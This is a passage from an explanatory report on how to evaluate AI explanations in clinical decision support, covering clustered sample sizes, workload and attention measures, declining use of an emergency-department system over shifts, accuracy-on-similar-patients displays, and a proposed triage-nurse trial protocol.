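If ten clinicians each judge 20 cases, and judgments by the same clinician have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 judgments are equivalent to 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 200 / 2.9, or about 69 independent judgments. Adding cases helps little. Forty cases each would double the work but raise the effective sample size only to 82, and with ten clinicians it can't exceed 100, however many cases they judge. Twenty clinicians with ten cases each would also make 200 judgments, but these would be equivalent to about 105 independent ones.

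This formula suits a study in which each clinician sees one kind of display. If every clinician sees both kinds, differences in general caution mostly cancel out, and the variation that matters is how differently clinicians respond to the change in display. The analysis still has to account for which clinician made each judgment. In *AI-assisted vs. textbook-based vs. blended learning for acute abdomen diagnosis*, 72 emergency interns made ten decisions each, and the researchers treated each intern's decisions as correlated. If that correlation were 0.1, the 720 decisions would provide about as much information as 379 independent ones.

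Decisions also cluster by case. The CORONET study recorded 46 decisions about wrong advice, but they concerned only two patients. Recruiting 1,000 more clinicians would show very precisely how clinicians respond to those two errors, but not how they respond to others.

### Self-report, workload and attention

Clinicians' opinions are still worth collecting, because they can reveal problems that performance figures miss. In the ultrasound study, participants' errors fell once they had AI support, but their average agreement that they would be comfortable using such a tool in practice also fell, from 4.30 to 3.50 out of 5. A hospital that looked only at the errors would not have known that staff might avoid the tool.

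Averages can also hide disagreement. In the CORONET study, average reassurance didn't change significantly, but 35% of participants felt less reassured with explanations and 22% felt more reassured. Reports should show how many participants changed in each direction.

Confidence is most useful when researchers compare it with accuracy. Participants who found the ultrasound explanations helpful rated their confidence as 2 and as 4 out of 5 more often, and as 3 less often. Nicolson and colleagues think these participants were using the explanations to judge when to be confident. If so, their errors should be smaller when they rate their confidence as 4 than as 2, which researchers can't check from an average confidence score.

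Gambetti and colleagues report that explanations often increase mental effort. Researchers can measure this with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with six ratings, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They can also give the nurse an extra task, such as pressing a button whenever a monitor beeps. If she responds more slowly when the chart is on screen, the chart is probably taking up attention she needs for other things.

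Eye tracking helps show why an explanation had no effect. If nurses never looked at the explanation, the remedy may be a better layout. If they looked at it for ten seconds but their decisions didn't change, its content may be the problem. But looking at an explanation doesn't show that someone understood or used it. Click records are a cheaper substitute when clinicians have to click a button to see the explanation.

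To judge the explanation fairly, researchers should compare all the nurses who had access to it, including those who never opened it, with those who didn't have access. Comparing nurses who opened it with nurses who didn't would be misleading, because nurses may open it mainly for difficult patients, which would make it look harmful.

### Differences between clinicians

The ultrasound study found that explanations seemed to help some people and hurt others, but researchers need many cases per person to be sure of this. Suppose a nurse's underlying accuracy is 75% both with and without explanations. If she judges 20 cases each way, her two scores could easily differ by 15 percentage points by chance, and occasionally by more than 25. In a group of ten such nurses, some would appear to benefit and others to get worse even if the explanations did nothing. A statistical model can estimate how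 much the effect of explanations varies between people beyond what chance would produce.

If real differences between clinicians remain, Nicolson and colleagues suggest trying to reduce them before giving each clinician a different explanation, for example by linking explanations to diagnostic guidelines or training people to read them. None of their participants had used heatmaps to analyse images before. A later study could randomly assign clinicians to training and check whether their responses become more alike.

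### What happens after the first week?

An explanation that works in a one-hour experiment can still fail in a hospital because people stop opening it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a decision support system based on several language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the system. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

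Doctors also used the system less as a shift went on. The odds that a doctor opened it fell by 28% with each additional hour (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who used it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 36% after four hours and 13% after eight. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but other causes are possible, such as a more crowded department later in the shift. Future studies should therefore record crowding and patient mix along with the hour of the shift.

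The trial also shows why a comparison unit matters. *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (Ynetnews, 2026) had reported the developers' claim that the system cut admission time by an hour. In the trial, patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. The system may still have sped up admission, but this evidently didn't shorten the total stay. Comparing only two units gives weak evidence either way, because differences between their staff or patients could hide an effect of the system or be mistaken for one.

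Clinicians keep using some tools for longer. In Griot and colleagues' 30-day Brussels pilot, 18 of 28 physicians used the records assistant every day, and five stopped after first trying it. The physicians mostly used it for work on patient records, and help with records may save time more obviously than advice does.

A study should measure how often clinicians use an explanation as a separate outcome, recorded by week and by hour of shift. If a chart improves decisions by 5 percentage points when nurses open it, but they open it for only 30% of patients, the average improvement across all patients is at most about 1.5 points, unless they choose the patients it helps most.

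Long studies can also test what clinicians learn. One radiology experiment in the survey by Gambetti and colleagues compared good and poor AI systems, with and without explanations. Radiologists learned false lessons from the poor systems, and explanations reduced this effect. Researchers could test for this at triage by removing the model for a day after several months of use and checking whether nurses' unaided decisions had improved or worsened.

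### Past reliability as a rival

The space beside a score may be better used to show how often the model was right about similar patients than to chart the influential inputs. This would more directly help the nurse decide whether to believe the score, without explaining how the model calculated it.

In their income experiment, Behzad and colleagues tested this idea by asking 272 members of the public to judge whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. One group had no AI help. The others saw the AI's prediction, either alone or with its overall accuracy (80%), its confidence in that prediction, or its accuracy for similar people. To group similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict when the AI would be right. People at the same end point of the tree formed a group, and the display showed how often the AI had been right for that group.

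*Beyond Predictions* reports that the AI's confidence and its accuracy for similar people both helped participants decide when to trust it, and that accuracy for similar people helped slightly more. It also reports that any information about performance improved decisions. But *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), which shares several authors and appears to describe the same experiment, reports that showing overall accuracy didn't improve decisions. It adds that participants made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the AI, so a study that measured only understanding would have missed that benefit.

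*Beyond Confidence Scores* also reports that accuracy for similar people was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. This is surprising, because the researchers had chosen cases in which the accuracy and confidence figures were both above 80% or both below it. When the confidence figure was high, the accuracy figure was therefore high too, so participants can't have seen it as a clear warning, although it may have been less extreme. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which triage nurses rarely do, so the result may not carry over to a hospital.

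At triage, the display might state that the model had rated 20 similar patients as high risk and been right about 13. That is 65%, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 82%. With 200 patients, the range would narrow to 58% to 71%, but a group that large would probably include people less like the patient being assessed. If the software groups patients only by age and vital signs, the figure also won't show errors linked to registration desk 2.

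### A protocol for the triage case

The following study would compare the bar chart with its main rivals.

1. **Participants.** Recruit 60 triage nurses with varied experience from several emergency departments.
2. **Cases.** Prepare 40 cases from past patients. The model's advice is right in 32 and wrong in eight, and the wrong cases include both errors that the chart reveals and errors that it doesn't. A panel agrees the correct urgency category and suitable next steps beforehand.
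3. **Displays.** Compare the score alone, the score with a sham explanation, the score with the bar chart, and the score with the model's record on similar patients. Each nurse sees ten cases with each display, two of them with wrong advice. Randomise the order of the displays, and rotate the cases so that each one appears with every display.
4. **Conditions.** Hold four sessions of ten cases, two before a shift and two after one. Allow four minutes per case and include the same planned interruptions in every session.
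5. **Decisions.** Record the urgency category and next action after the advice. Ask a random half of the nurses for a first judgment as well.
6. **Main results.** Report how often nurses follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, as separate figures for each display.
7. **Tests of the criteria.** Have a panel that doesn't know which display the nurse saw rate her next action. In the chart session, randomly give half the nurses charts from a retrained model that produces the same scores, and compare the two groups' decisions. Leave comprehension questions until the end of the last session, because asking them earlier would teach nurses to study the chart.
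8. **Other measures.** Record time per case, workload and confidence, and track eye movements for some of the nurses.

This design produces 120 judgments of wrong advice per display. With a modest allowance for clustering, it could reliably detect a change of about 19 percentage points or more. It would probably detect the 25-point rise from 60% to 85% in the worked example, but miss a rise from 60% to 70%. To rule out a 5-point rise with reasonable certainty, the study would need about 1,200 independent judgments of wrong advice per display. A study of 60 nurses can therefore identify a clearly harmful display but can't show that a display is safe.

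Researchers should then test the best display in a live trial lasting several months, with no planted errors. They could randomly assign nurses to see either that display or the score alone. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised clinicians in a similar way at 16 clinics in Kenya (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The triage trial should record how often nurses miss patients who need critical care, how long patients wait, and how often nurses still open the explanation late in a shift. It should also record how long patients wait when a nurse moves the man ahead of them in the queue.
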